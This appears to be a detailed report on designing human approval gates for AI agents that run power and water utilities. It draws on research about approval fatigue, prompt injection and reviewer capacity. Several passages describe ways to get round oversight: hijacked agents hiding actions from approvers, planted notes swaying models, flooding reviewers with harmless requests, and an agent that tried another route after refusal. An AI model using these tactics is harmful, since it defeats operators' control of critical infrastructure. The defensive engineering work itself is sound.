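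The objection largely holds against applying the rule to attackers, but it is much less convincing against applying it to utilities. Utilities mostly obey the law, inspectors can visit them, and their agents can do serious harm by accident. Requiring a utility to approve each action also obstructs criminals who hijack its agent, even though the criminals ignore the law.

The other reply is that the rule could govern AI developers. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on what AI systems may do. Authorities typically enforce limits on use through penalties after a violation, while limits on AI systems can also take the form of design requirements. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between leading AI scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* similarly puts the onus on developers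 to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

Per-action approval would be hard to enforce through the model itself, because a model usually cannot tell whether the person who says "approved" is the shift supervisor or an intruder with the supervisor's password. A developer can train a model to refuse to attack infrastructure, but only the utility can make sure that the right person has approved a command. Even refusal is hard to guarantee. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that developers of many systems based on language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line, and argues that those developers should change the design instead of asking for a looser red line.

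Some attackers will also use models whose safeguards they have removed. Dubber and Lazar therefore propose that operators divide their networks into segments and keep manual overrides, so that staff can still run the pumps by hand when they no longer trust the digital controls.

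## How an approval step is built into a control system

Engineers can build most of an approval gate from existing parts, but some of those parts prove less than they appear to.

### Nine steps from proposal to log

Suppose an agent at a utility wants to open a substation breaker so that a crew can work on a power line.

1. The agent proposes the action as a structured request that names the breaker and the command. It has no password or key for the breaker itself.
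2. Software outside the agent classifies the request as forbidden, allowed or in need of approval.
3. A person sees the device, the command, any value, the state of the plant and the predicted effect.
4. The person proves who they are, for instance with a security key.
5. If they agree, their key signs an approval that covers exactly this action and expires after a set time.
6. An enforcement point, which every command to the breaker has to pass, compares the command with the approval.
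7. The breaker opens.
8. Sensors confirm the result. It helps to check the current in the line as well as the breaker's own position signal, because a faulty contact can report the wrong position.
9. A log records the request, the approval, the command and the result.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes the automatic parts of such a gate, built for a small simulated grid. The agent can choose from only four types of command: change a generator's output, open a branch of the network, disconnect some load, or do nothing. Before releasing a command, the software calculates how power would flow afterwards and checks that no part of the grid would be cut off and no limit exceeded. If the command fails the check, the software blocks it and sends a person a list of the limits it would have broken. A per-action rule would also require a person to approve commands that pass.

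In 500 simulated attacks on the agent, a random generator standing in for the agent proposed 421 unsafe commands. The software released none of them, while a filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 through. The software's result is less impressive than it sounds, because Rafy used the same grid model to define unsafe commands and to decide which commands to release.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for classifying commands. The software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person, including commands that nobody anticipated. Some products instead let the agent decide when to ask a person. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Framework supports agents that ask for help when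 their confidence falls below a threshold. That would not help with an agent that is confident and wrong, like the Claude model that mistook real systems for a simulation.

Classifying commands is harder in a control system than in an office. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, a command to write the number 40 to a certain register looks the same whether the register holds a pump speed or a display setting. The gate needs a map of what each register does at that plant. If an engineer reprograms the controller and forgets to update the map, it becomes wrong.

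The log needs protection too. In Rafy's design, each entry has a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the entry *r* and the digest before it:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ)

Changing an old entry changes every later digest, so an auditor can detect the change. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the digests, so the utility should regularly store a recent digest somewhere else.

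### What the approval has to contain

An approval can be written as a tuple:

*A* = (*d*, *c*, *v*, *R*, *e*, *p*)

Here *d* is the device, *c* the command, *v* the value, *R* the set of plant states in which the approval holds, *e* the expiry time and *p* the approver. Suppose a command (*d*′, *c*′, *v*′) reaches the enforcement point at time *t*, when the plant is in state *x*(*t*). The enforcement point should let it through only if

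The control system carries out a command only if the device, the command and its value all match what a person approved, and that person has the authority to approve that command on that device. The approval must not have expired, and the system must be in one of the states in which the command is permitted.

It must also check that the signature is valid and that nobody has used the approval before. The signature has to cover the whole tuple, or someone could keep the signature and change the value.

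*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reduces the requirements to two. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that is executed. The second requirement is borrowed from European payment rules, which link the code a customer enters to the amount and the payee, so that changing either invalidates the code. An approval for "tonight's chlorine adjustments" would not meet this requirement, because it would cover adjustments of any size.

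Single-use approval matters most for relative commands. If a person approves "raise chlorine by 0.2" and the agent sends the command three times, the set point rises by 0.6. Repeating "set chlorine to 1.2" changes nothing, so absolute values are safer. Single use is also fairly easy to enforce. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a test in which software rejected all 452 attempts to reuse an approval token straight away.

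The payment rules have no equivalent of the required state *R*. A ten-minute delay after approval usually doesn't change the effect of a bank transfer, but it may change the effect of opening a breaker.

### A breaker and a change in load

Two lines, A and B, supply a substation and share its load equally. Each can carry 60 MW. At 14:00 the load is 50 MW, and the agent proposes to open the breaker on line A, which would leave line B carrying all 50 MW. The shift supervisor approves this at 14:02. The approval expires at 14:12 and requires line B to be in service and the load to be at most 54 MW, which is 10% below line B's rating.

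At 14:07 a steelworks starts a 16 MW furnace, which raises the load to 66 MW. At 14:09 the repair crew reports that it is ready, and the agent sends the command.

| Condition | In the approval | At 14:09 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Breaker on line A | Breaker on line A | Yes |
| Command | Open | Open | Yes |
| Value | None | None | Yes |
| Line B | In service | In service | Yes |
| Load | At most 54 MW | 66 MW | No |
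| Time | Before 14:12 | 14:09 | Yes |
| Approver | Authorised supervisor | Same supervisor | Yes |

The enforcement point blocks the command and the breaker stays closed. Without the load condition, the approval would still have been valid, and line B would have carried 10% more than its rating. If line B's protection had then disconnected it, the substation would have lost both lines. Shortening the approval's expiry time would not remove the need for this condition, because a furnace can start even one minute after an approval.

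The agent must not be able to raise the 54 MW limit itself. It can submit a new request, and the supervisor may decide to wait until the furnace has finished.

The check also needs recent data. If the control centre polls the substation every 60 seconds, its last reading can be almost a minute old and might not reflect a furnace that started 30 seconds before the command. The enforcement point should therefore request a new reading just before it releases the command. The load could still change before the breaker moves, and the margin covers small changes but not another furnace starting.

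Recent data can still be wrong. If line B can really carry only 48 MW, 20% less than the records show, even the original 50 MW would overload it, but the gate would have allowed the command. In Rafy's tests, the software accepted 30.09% of unsafe commands when every line's real rating was 20% below the recorded one. Errors of up to 20% in the load readings had a smaller effect, with 5.63% accepted, partly because errors in different directions can cancel out.

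Deliberately falsified data is worse, because the agent and the gate may both rely on it. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a local grid with 26 solar installations. An agent asked to let some of them export more power, which could push the voltage too high, and an attacker falsified the data from the solar equipment. A gate that simulated each request and used standard tests for bad data approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Xia's own gate, which also used voltage readings from customers' smart meters that the attacker could not alter, approved 3.1%. It also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the voltage limit.

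The gate's security also depends on how it uses the extra readings. Xia's gate adds the predicted voltage rise directly to the measured voltage. Xia also tested a version that feeds the same smart meter readings into the software that estimates the state of the whole grid. Attacks designed for each gate got 20% of unsafe requests past the first and 78% past the second. For the breaker, the equivalent of Xia's gate would be a separate meter on line B whose reading goes straight to the enforcement point.

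Xia's gate can also make a quarter or half of the requested change first and compare the grid's response with the prediction. This can reveal mistakes in the utility's records. The same method could work for a chlorine dose if the gate waits long enough for the result, but not for a breaker, which can only be open or closed.

### What the approver sees

A supervisor who sees the same false readings as the agent will probably agree with it. A supervisor who sees only the agent's description of its proposed action is even less able to catch the error.

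Kodathala and colleagues describe a compromised agent that emails a report to the user's boss, as asked, but also sends a hidden copy to an outsider. The agent's description of the action does not mention the copy. They showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved it. They then replaced the description with a card that separate software had generated from the actual command, and all 15 refused. Across a larger set of attacks, the card raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. It also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how well a shift supervisor would do.

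For a breaker, the approval screen should show the device name and current load from the control system and the predicted effect from a simulation, for example, "Opens the breaker on line A. Line B will carry 50 of 60 MW." The agent's explanation can be useful, but it should appear in a separate box labelled as unverified.

The screen also has to show what the particular device will do, which may differ from what the command appears to mean. In DNP3, a protocol common in the power industry, a command can specify five pulses of 100 milliseconds each. According to an ABB manual on ManualsLib, one ABB device would send those five pulses. The GE relay in ManualsLib's *DNP ETHERNET PROTOCOL SETTINGS* ignores the count and timing and switches the point on. A gate could therefore pass only the approved command to both devices, and one of them could still do something the approver did not expect.

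A typical security key signs a request without showing it, so the person approving the request has to trust the screen. Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from moving the approval to a second device, such as a phone, when trusted software already generated the display. A utility could therefore probably use an ordinary control-room terminal, provided the agent cannot change what the terminal displays or press its buttons.

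### Safeguards that control systems already have

**Select-before-operate** splits a command into two messages. The control centre first selects an output, such as a breaker's opening coil, and the device acts only when a matching "operate" message follows. In DNP3, according to AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), the operate message must be the next request the device receives and must arrive within a time limit set in the device. The GE relay allows 10 seconds.

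IEC 61850, a family of standards for substation communication, has a stricter version. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* explains that only the client that selected the device can continue the sequence. The device also monitors the resulting status, and a final message ends the sequence.

The select-and-operate sequence confirms that the device received the intended command and, in the stricter version, that the select and operate messages came from the same client. It does not show that a person chose the command, because an AI agent could issue it through a script or a controller program. Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3.selectOperateBinary* documents a function that lets a Python script issue the select-and-operate command, and Beckhoff's *Client* shows how a controller program can do the same in IEC 61850.

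The gate should get human approval before sending either message, then send both in quick succession. If the approval came between them, the approver would have only 10 seconds, which is too short for a considered decision. With AVEVA's software, the approver would also be looking at old data, because the software stops polling the device while a selection is pending. Many devices, including the GE relay, also accept direct commands without a selection. An ABB manual on ManualsLib describes a setting that determines whether a selection is necessary. A utility that relies on the two-message sequence has to disable direct commands.

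**Message security** under IEC 62351, a set of standards for protecting power-system protocols, can include a code that the sender computes with a secret key and adds to the message. The receiver can use the code to verify that the sender had the key and that nobody altered the message on the way, but cannot tell whether a person or an agent used the key. If the agent's software has the key, every command it sends will pass this check. The enforcement point should therefore keep the key and use it only after checking the approval.

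**A two-person rule** requires two authorised people to approve the same action, so the tuple contains two different approvers. It proves that two sets of credentials were used, which protects against one stolen login or one malicious employee. It adds much less if both people rely on the same screen and that screen shows false data. Having one approver in the control room and another at the substation would be better, because the second can see the equipment. A water works with one person on duty at night could hardly use the rule for routine actions.

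**Physical mode switches** determine whether a device accepts remote commands. SEL, which makes equipment for substations, recommends on a product page using an input for local or remote control. ABB also provides a blocking input that, while active, prevents any command from switching the outputs it covers. A switch shows that someone allowed remote control at some point, but it does not identify a particular command. It suits rare actions such as loading a new PLC program, where an engineer could turn a key before the job and turn it back afterward. If staff leave the switch on "remote" for convenience, it gives no protection.

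**Hard-wired interlocks** are circuits that prevent an action unless a physical condition holds. For example, an interlock can cut power to an isolator's motor while the breaker is closed, so that the isolator never interrupts a heavy current. It works regardless of who gave the command, and software cannot override it. But it covers only the condition that engineers wired in, not the load on line B. "Interlock" can also mean a software setting. Schneider Electric's *Configure an Output Point or Pulse Action’s Interlock Properties* describes a "remote control enabled" condition that engineers configure in the device, so an agent with permission to change the configuration might be able to remove it.

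### Devices that accept commands from anyone

An approval step is useless if the device also obeys commands that bypass it, as many devices do. In February 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on this problem based on interviews with operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* explains that older industrial protocols do not authenticate the sender, so anyone with access to the network can impersonate a device or send it commands.

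Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than two decades, as CISA told operators in a passage quoted by MeriTalk. Operators said they didn't use them partly because upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally. Many also assumed that security meant encrypting all their traffic, which would make faults harder to diagnose. An approval gate needs only signing, which proves who sent a message and that it hasn't been altered, while leaving it readable.

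Operators also worried that signing would take too long on devices with weak processors, since IEC 61850 allows at most 3 milliseconds for certain protection messages. That is a good reason to exempt protection messages from the approval step, but not an instruction to open a breaker for maintenance, which can easily be delayed by a second.

Operators also feared that an expired certificate, the digital document that links a key to its owner, could make a device discard a critical safety message. Some considered not enforcing expiry dates at first. It may be safer to accept a protection message with an expired certificate and raise an alarm. But the enforcement point should block a command whose approval has expired, because the plant may have changed.

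Operators can put a gateway in front of old equipment to authenticate its traffic, which is cheaper than replacing the equipment. The device keeps using its old protocol behind the gateway. The gateway protects only the connections that pass through it, and most devices have others, such as an engineer's laptop, a supplier's remote maintenance link, a second control centre or the buttons on the front panel. The scripts that NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned about in August can write to Siemens PLCs directly.

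A utility can close some of these routes by setting a controller to accept changes only from named workstations and by turning on the controller's write protection. It has to leave at least one open so that staff can operate the equipment when the gate or the agent fails. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise operators to make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agent must not have access to that emergency route. The utility should also compare each device's record of commands with the gate's log, because a command that appears only in the device's record bypassed the gate.

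### Where to put the gate

The easiest place to put an approval step is **in the model**, by training or instructing it to ask before acting. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* calls such an instruction advisory, because the model may ignore it. Xia tested Claude models as the agents and found that they often checked the grid data against smart meters even when not required to. However, a misleading note planted in their input could lead them to approve unsafe requests. When Xia gave them the gate as a tool, they used it in 93% to 100% of runs. A cooperative model therefore makes a gate work more smoothly but should not serve as the gate itself.

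A gate **in the agent software** intercepts each action before it leaves the agent's computer. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a gate that checks actions against a written policy in a median of 53 milliseconds. In a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, participants persuaded the model to take a prohibited action 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. Under a restrictive policy, a similar group failed in all 879 attempts. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), the gate's policy is stored in a cloud registry. This would be a problem for a control network without an internet connection.

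This position has two further weaknesses. First, a compromised agent may be able to interfere with software on its own computer. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten widely differing agent platforms. They were able to test eight for whether an action could be changed after approval, and in four it could. Second, the approval request may not show everything a command will do. Most of the 15 products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ask for approval of single commands or calls, such as a terminal command. At a utility, one terminal command could start a script that opens 40 breakers.

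A gate **on the network**, between the agent and the control system, runs on a separate machine and can work out what physical action each message would cause before asking for approval. It can also hold the passwords and keys, so the agent can't misuse them. It receives data from the whole plant, which it needs to check conditions such as the load on line B. It can't block commands that reach the device by another route.

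The revised US guidance may support this design. The draft fourth revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), released on 21 September, adds guidelines on protecting system management functions and on "zero trust", the principle that a connection should not be trusted merely because it comes from inside the network. In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on AI, but AI is not among the main changes NIST listed in September. Comments on the draft closed on 30 November, and the 2023 edition remains the current final version.

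A gate **in the device** is the hardest to bypass, because a breaker controller that verifies approvals itself will reject an unapproved command that arrives by any route. But few old controllers have the memory or processing power for this. A device also usually has only its own measurements, so the controller on line A could check an approval's signature and expiry time but might not have the load on line B.

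Most utilities would probably do best with a gate on the network that holds the only keys the agent can use, plus fixed limits and interlocks in the devices to prevent the worst outcomes. As they replace old controllers, they can buy ones that verify signatures, starting with the equipment that could do the most harm.

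## Speed, volume and the attention of the person approving

An approval can prevent harm only if the person giving it has enough time to decide and enough attention to notice a mistake. Some events on a power grid are over before anyone could read a request. Others leave enough time to review each request, but an AI agent can send so many requests that people stop reading them properly.

### Where a human decision fits

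When a power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency starts to fall. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) notes that this happens daily in North America. Other generators have governors, which work like cruise control in a car and raise output as frequency drops. If frequency still falls to a preset limit, relays cut off some customers (load shedding). Software called automatic generation control, which collects data every two to six seconds, then adjusts power stations until frequency is back to normal.

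| Action | Typical time | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| A protective relay opens a breaker | A fraction of a second | The settings, in advance |
| Governors raise output | Milliseconds to seconds | The settings, in advance |
| Relays shed load | Fractions of a second to seconds | The settings, in advance |
| Automatic generation control restores frequency | 1 to 10 minutes | The targets, plus manual adjustments |
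| Operators switch equipment by hand | Usually minutes | Each operation |
| Operators bring in reserves or start up another plant | 10 minutes to hours | Each step |

European rules similarly require the first automatic response to begin within 2 seconds and allow it up to 30 seconds to reach full strength, according to the German university FAU (2025).

In NERC's example from the western US grid, frequency reached its lowest point about 10 seconds after a generator failed. An operator who took 30 seconds to approve a response would be too late. An operator who took two minutes could still approve starting a reserve plant or giving a power station a new target in time, but not each correction on the way to that target.

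The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows that a manual step can take too long when grid conditions change within seconds. Voltage began rising at 12:32:00, and the last link to France disconnected 84 seconds later. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage when connected, but operators had to switch them by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) that operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching required processing time.

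The same operators had managed slower problems that day. In the half hour before the collapse, they calmed two episodes of oscillation, each lasting a few minutes, by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These measures also raised the voltage.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. Enlit World describes a more cautious recommendation, to analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach. Either way, the case supports fixed automation that engineers can test beforehand, but gives little support for an AI agent that chooses its own response.

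Speed alone is also not enough. Load shedding activated as designed in both countries but failed to stop the collapse, because it was meant to correct low frequency and high voltage caused the collapse.

### The governance latency gap

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires action faster than human judgement, approval or accountability procedures allow. In their example, a smart grid (a power grid with extensive digital sensing and control) may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer.

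The test case is a hypothetical substation network with a defence system that monitors its traffic. The system detects what look like malicious commands to protective relays and classifies them as a high-confidence threat. Within milliseconds, and without human approval, it isolates the affected parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys.

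All of these are actions on the data network. Yazdinejad and colleagues write that, in current practice, such a system would typically not be allowed to change a relay's protection logic or switch physical equipment without human authorisation. The scenario is therefore mostly compatible with requiring human approval for the actions where it matters most. It conflicts with a per-action rule over isolation, which can make operators lose control of a substation.

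The milliseconds come from a scenario and were not measured. A malicious command already on its way to a relay may leave only milliseconds to respond, but an intruder still exploring the network may leave hours. Yazdinejad and colleagues also describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

Their remedy includes an "escalation threshold", which says when the system must stop acting alone. It applies if any of these conditions is met:

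- a time limit has passed
- the system's confidence is too low
- the risk is too high
- the effect on outsiders is too large

The system must then request authorisation or switch to a more limited safe mode. The safe mode is useful at a site where there may be nobody to answer at night. The confidence condition is weaker, since an agent can be very confident and still be wrong. The proposal also lets the system alter protected equipment under "emergency authority", so a law based on it would have to specify who can declare an emergency.

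### How many reviewers a busy agent needs

Even without emergencies, an agent can produce more requests than people can review. The basic calculation is

reviewers needed = actions per hour × hours per review

The intrusion at Hugging Face left a log of more than 17,000 events, which illustrates how much an agent can do. If an agent at a utility took 17,000 actions in 48 hours, a person who had to approve every one would need to review about 354 an hour.

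| Time per review | Total review time | People working without pause |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 142 hours | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 567 hours | 12 |

Nobody works for 48 hours without pause. With eight-hour shifts, three posts would take 18 shifts and twelve posts would take 72.

Three reviewers would also be too few in practice, because requests arrive unevenly. Together, the reviewers could handle 360 requests an hour, barely more than the agent sends. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about ten minutes before anyone opens a request, and the state of the plant can change in that time. A fourth reviewer would cut the wait to about 14 seconds.

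The 48 hours are an assumption, and the real intrusion lasted about four days, which would halve the number of reviewers. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, most of the actions failed.

A sensible rule would require approval only for listed commands. If one action in 50 were a listed command, the utility would have 340 requests in 48 hours, or about seven an hour. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about a quarter of one person's time. The rule's definition of a consequential action therefore affects staffing far more than review speed does.

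### What alarms reveal about an operator's limits

Control rooms have decades of experience with alarms, which also need an operator's attention. EEMUA 191, an engineering guideline first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, a later standard, both set targets for alarm rates. The control-system maker Emerson summarises them as a long-term maximum of 12 new alarms an hour for one operator. According to ABB, EEMUA 191's target for steady operation is lower, at less than one alarm every 10 minutes, and the guideline recommends fewer than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major upset.

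Many plants have far more alarms than these targets allow. EEMUA recommends an average of 144 alarms a day, but the Energy Institute (2011) gave a figure of 2,000 a day for the power industry, with a peak of 350 in 10 minutes. The magazine Chemical Engineering warns that operators may manage 10 alarms in 10 minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, calls anything above that rate an "alarm flood".

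An agent that sends 354 requests an hour sends about 30 times the long-term maximum. Even seven requests an hour would put the operator slightly over the maximum, because the operator also has to deal with alarms. At the recommended average of six alarms an hour, the total would be 13.

The comparison is rough, partly because the alarm targets rest largely on companies' practical experience. An alarm also signals that something is wrong, whereas most requests from a good agent will be fine, so operators can more easily stop paying attention to requests. A request may also take longer to understand. The alarm limits are therefore probably too high for approvals. Alarms and requests also tend to peak together, because a storm that sets off alarms will give a repair agent more to do.

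### How many harmful actions get through

The expected number of harmful actions that people approve by mistake is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of actions reviewed, *p* is the share that are harmful and *d* is the share of harmful actions that reviewers detect. Assume that one in 1,000 of the 17,000 actions is harmful, which makes 17. These detection rates are also assumptions, not measurements:

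| Detection rate | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 15.3 |

*N* and *d* are probably related, though the formula makes them look independent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for a coding agent, one that asks a person for approval five times and another that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person answering the second guard is likely to approve a malicious one out of habit, so more oversight produces a worse result.

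Asking less often has its own cost, because the software that chooses which actions to send to a person will miss some harmful ones. If it sends a share *s* of the harmful actions for review, the number that get through becomes

*N* × *p* × (1 − *s* × *d*)

Suppose reviewers detect 10% of the harmful actions they see when they review every request, and 60% when they review only requests selected by software. If the software selects 90% of the harmful actions, then out of 17, an average of 7.8 get through with selection, compared with 15.3 without it. Selection helps here because the detection rate rises so much. If it rose only from 10% to 11%, the harmful actions missed by the software would outweigh the gain.

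An attacker can exploit the same weakness by making a hijacked agent send hundreds of harmless requests before the harmful one. A limit on requests per hour would make that harder.

### How well people check

The best recent data on approval come from AI coding agents, which ask before running commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless.

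The same article reports a more informative experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check using an AI model blocked 89% of the same commands.

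The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These results are worrying for approval gates, but a control room differs in several ways. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, while a shift operator knows the plant and is responsible for it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in automated approval, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But dangerous requests at a utility would probably be rarer and less obvious than the planted ones, and so harder to catch.

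The decline is milder in professional work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written code, carried out by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten submissions. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

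The AI-written code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, but they think habituation fits the fall in comments better. Their setting resembles a control room in that experienced people reviewed real work, but code reviewers can wait for hours, and the median wait grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Older experiments tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online gig workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts working in their own field found much weaker evidence or none. This is somewhat reassuring about trained operators, but an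 expert who judges a few hard cases well may still do badly after dozens of routine requests on a night shift.

Control-room simulators could test this directly. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant with four groups of 23 participants, one of which had an AI system advising it. Most were chemical engineering students. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a related design in which participants had to acknowledge an AI suggestion before following it. Researchers could add occasional wrong suggestions to such a simulator and measure how many of them experienced operators accept after one hour and after eight.

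Bad approval screens make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of these, requests were approved automatically, for instance because users had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without explaining what it would do. A utility can prevent operators from switching off the prompts, but it cannot ensure that they read them.

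### What each remedy gives up

A utility can reduce the number of approvals in several ways. To compare them, suppose an agent sends 480 listed commands a day and each takes two minutes to review. Suppose also that 5% of the commands are irreversible, that they come in sequences of 12 which take ten minutes each to review, and that 10% fall outside preset limits.

| Remedy | Decisions a day | Review time | What it gives up |
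|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every command | 480 | 16 hours | Speed and, probably, attention |
| Approve only irreversible commands | 24 | 48 minutes | Review of reversible commands that still do harm |
| Approve sequences | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes | Freedom to adapt partway through |
| Standing approval within limits | 48 | 1 hour 36 minutes | Review of dangers the limits don't cover |
| Delay plus veto | None required | Up to 16 hours | Protection when nobody is watching |

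**Approving only irreversible commands** saves more time than any other remedy that still requires a person. It suits an agent whose ordinary mistakes staff will quickly notice and correct. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of programmers, suggests adding checkpoints so that people can undo an agent's mistakes instead of catching them all beforehand. At a plant, checkpoints would suit set points and controller programs. The utility has to decide in advance which commands are irreversible, and any it leaves off the list will run without human review. A long series of reversible changes can also end in serious harm.

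Approving a sequence of actions as a whole uses people's attention better than approving each action separately. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully. It does not prove that they would catch more dangers, because they may reject plans for reasons of taste rather than safety.

A plan also shows the agent's aim. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent tried another approach. At a substation, an operator might refuse to open one breaker, and the agent might then propose opening another that would cut off the same customers. Rejecting a plan should therefore stop all work on it until the operator and the agent's supervisor agree on what the plan is supposed to achieve.

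The price is flexibility. During a storm, conditions might change so often that submitting new plans would use up most of the time saved.

**Standing approval within limits** lets people decide in advance, when they are under less pressure, but they may not want to decide then. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately, some relied on automated review, and others set rules in advance that allowed an action, forbade it or told the agent to ask.

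The people who set rules saw an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for people who decided on each action separately, but their rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under this arrangement.

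This result is a reason not to assume that fewer requests mean better decisions. It applies only partly to utilities, because their limits would be set by engineers who know that chlorine must stay between 0.2 and 4.0 mg/L, rather than by people guessing what they might want later. Yan's participants also mostly avoided firm rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about firm, tested limits. A utility should still set its limits deliberately rather than let software turn repeated approvals into a standing approval. As *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep working.

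**Delay plus veto** means that the agent announces an action, waits for a set time and then goes ahead unless someone objects. It protects only if a person looks during the wait. If the operator checks the list every ten minutes and the delay is two minutes, they will see about one action in five before it happens. A longer delay raises that share but slows the agent, even when the action is harmless. For 40 switching operations in a row, a two-minute delay adds 80 minutes, the same as a two-minute approval for each, but gives less protection. Delay plus veto makes more sense for slow, reversible changes that can wait an hour or so.

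A combination seems best for most utilities. The AI system can make routine changes within tested limits without approval, and people can approve each switching plan as a whole. Irreversible commands and anything outside the limits would need separate approval. With the assumed numbers, an operator should then get a few requests an hour instead of 20, although operators dealing with many alarms might need even fewer.

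The utility could then test whether its approvers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that the gate will never carry out, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment, and recording how often operators refuse it. This would replace the assumed detection rate with a measured one. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes testing whether a preview of an action's effects leads to better decisions. All of these are cheaper than hiring eleven more reviewers, though no one has yet shown how much any of them would help in a control room.

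### When waiting causes the harm

Automatic defence is the hardest case for prior approval. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the extra damage an intruder would do during the wait, and *F* the harm of a mistaken disconnection. If a person would decide correctly after the wait, acting immediately is better when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *F*

Suppose a mistaken disconnection costs $50,000. If 20% of alerts are real, disconnecting without waiting for approval is worthwhile when the wait would allow more than $200,000 of extra damage in a real attack. If 90% are real, the threshold falls to about $5,600. The case for automatic defence therefore depends heavily on the share of alerts that are false, which a utility can measure by running the system for some months without letting it act.

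The harm from a mistaken disconnection also depends on what the system disconnects. Blocking an unknown outside address usually does little harm, and staff can undo it in seconds. Cutting a pumping station's data link is riskier. Yazdinejad and colleagues would have automatic measures expire unless a person renews them, which seems a good rule for data links. The system can act at once, and someone has to review the decision before the loss of control becomes dangerous.

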